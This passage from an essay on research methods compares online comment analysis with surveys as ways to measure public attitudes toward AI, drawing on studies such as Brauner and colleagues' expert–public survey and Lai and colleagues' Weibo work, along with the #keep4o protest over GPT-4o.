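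Wu's approach protects users better, but readers can't judge whether a post labelled "trust and relationship" expresses that. Paraphrasing is a reasonable compromise for sensitive comments, although it can remove the sarcasm or ambiguity that made a comment hard to label. Researchers could also ask permission to quote the few posts they most want to use, which would let people refuse if they have since deleted or regretted a post.

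### Do surveys give the same answers?

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 US survey by Elsey and Moss in which existential risk was not a prominent worry for most people, who were more concerned about things like losing jobs. This helps support the same finding in the comment studies, because a survey can also include people who never post comments. But the survey is now three years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

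A concern that few people raise unprompted in comments may still have wide support in surveys. For example, two-thirds of Americans in the latest AIMS survey supported a ban on developing sentient AI, a subject that hardly appears in most collections of comments. Surveys can show what people think about subjects they rarely consider, though some of their answers may be opinions they formed on the spot.

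Researchers can use surveys to separate judgements that comments usually mix. Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios for how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and for their overall value. As a result, even scenarios that few people would post about received roughly 230 ratings from the public.

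The experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when judging a scenario's overall value. If people in technical forums resemble these experts, a corpus that relies on such forums will make the public look more relaxed about AI than it is. This doesn't apply to every forum with many knowledgeable members. On LessWrong, for example, catastrophic risk is one of the main subjects.

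Lai and colleagues could compare Weibo posts with survey answers from the same country. Their survey of 934 people found three distinct grounds for trusting generative AI: its abilities, its warmth and emotional understanding, and whether it explains itself and gives sources. Warmth was much less prominent on Weibo, where emotional interaction with AI was a fairly small topic. People may therefore care about a chatbot's warmth without posting about it.

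That survey didn't perfectly represent China's population either. Its participants came from an online panel, their average age was 29, and 66% had at least a bachelor's degree. It also took place in December 2025, more than a year after the last Weibo posts. But survey researchers at least know whom they invited and can compare the participants with the population. Researchers who study comments usually don't know how old the commenters were or how many people read the same thing without commenting.

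### What can comments show that surveys can't?

A defender of comment analysis could reply that it was never meant to count opinions. Survey participants choose from answers a researcher has thought of, while commenters can introduce their own. Lai and colleagues argue that posts can reveal concerns a fixed questionnaire overlooks. For example, some commenters blamed publicity for self-driving car crashes.

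Comments are well suited to finding out which views exist, because a single clear comment can establish that someone holds a view, even if that person isn't typical. Researchers could then ask a representative sample about the arguments they find. They could also ask survey participants to explain their answers in their own words and label those explanations with the same codebook, which would provide reasons from a sample whose makeup is known.

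The argument about intensity is weaker but has some force. A survey might record both the person who posted 79 times under #keep4o and someone who mildly prefers the old model as preferring GPT-4o. Their posts show a difference in commitment, and such commitment can have consequences. OpenAI restored the model within days, although the protesters on X were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

The number of posts someone writes is an unreliable measure of how strongly they feel. Some people post more because they have more free time, enjoy arguing or gain followers, while someone in real distress may write once or not at all. In a survey, researchers can ask people directly how much an issue matters to them and what they would give up for it, including those who never posted.
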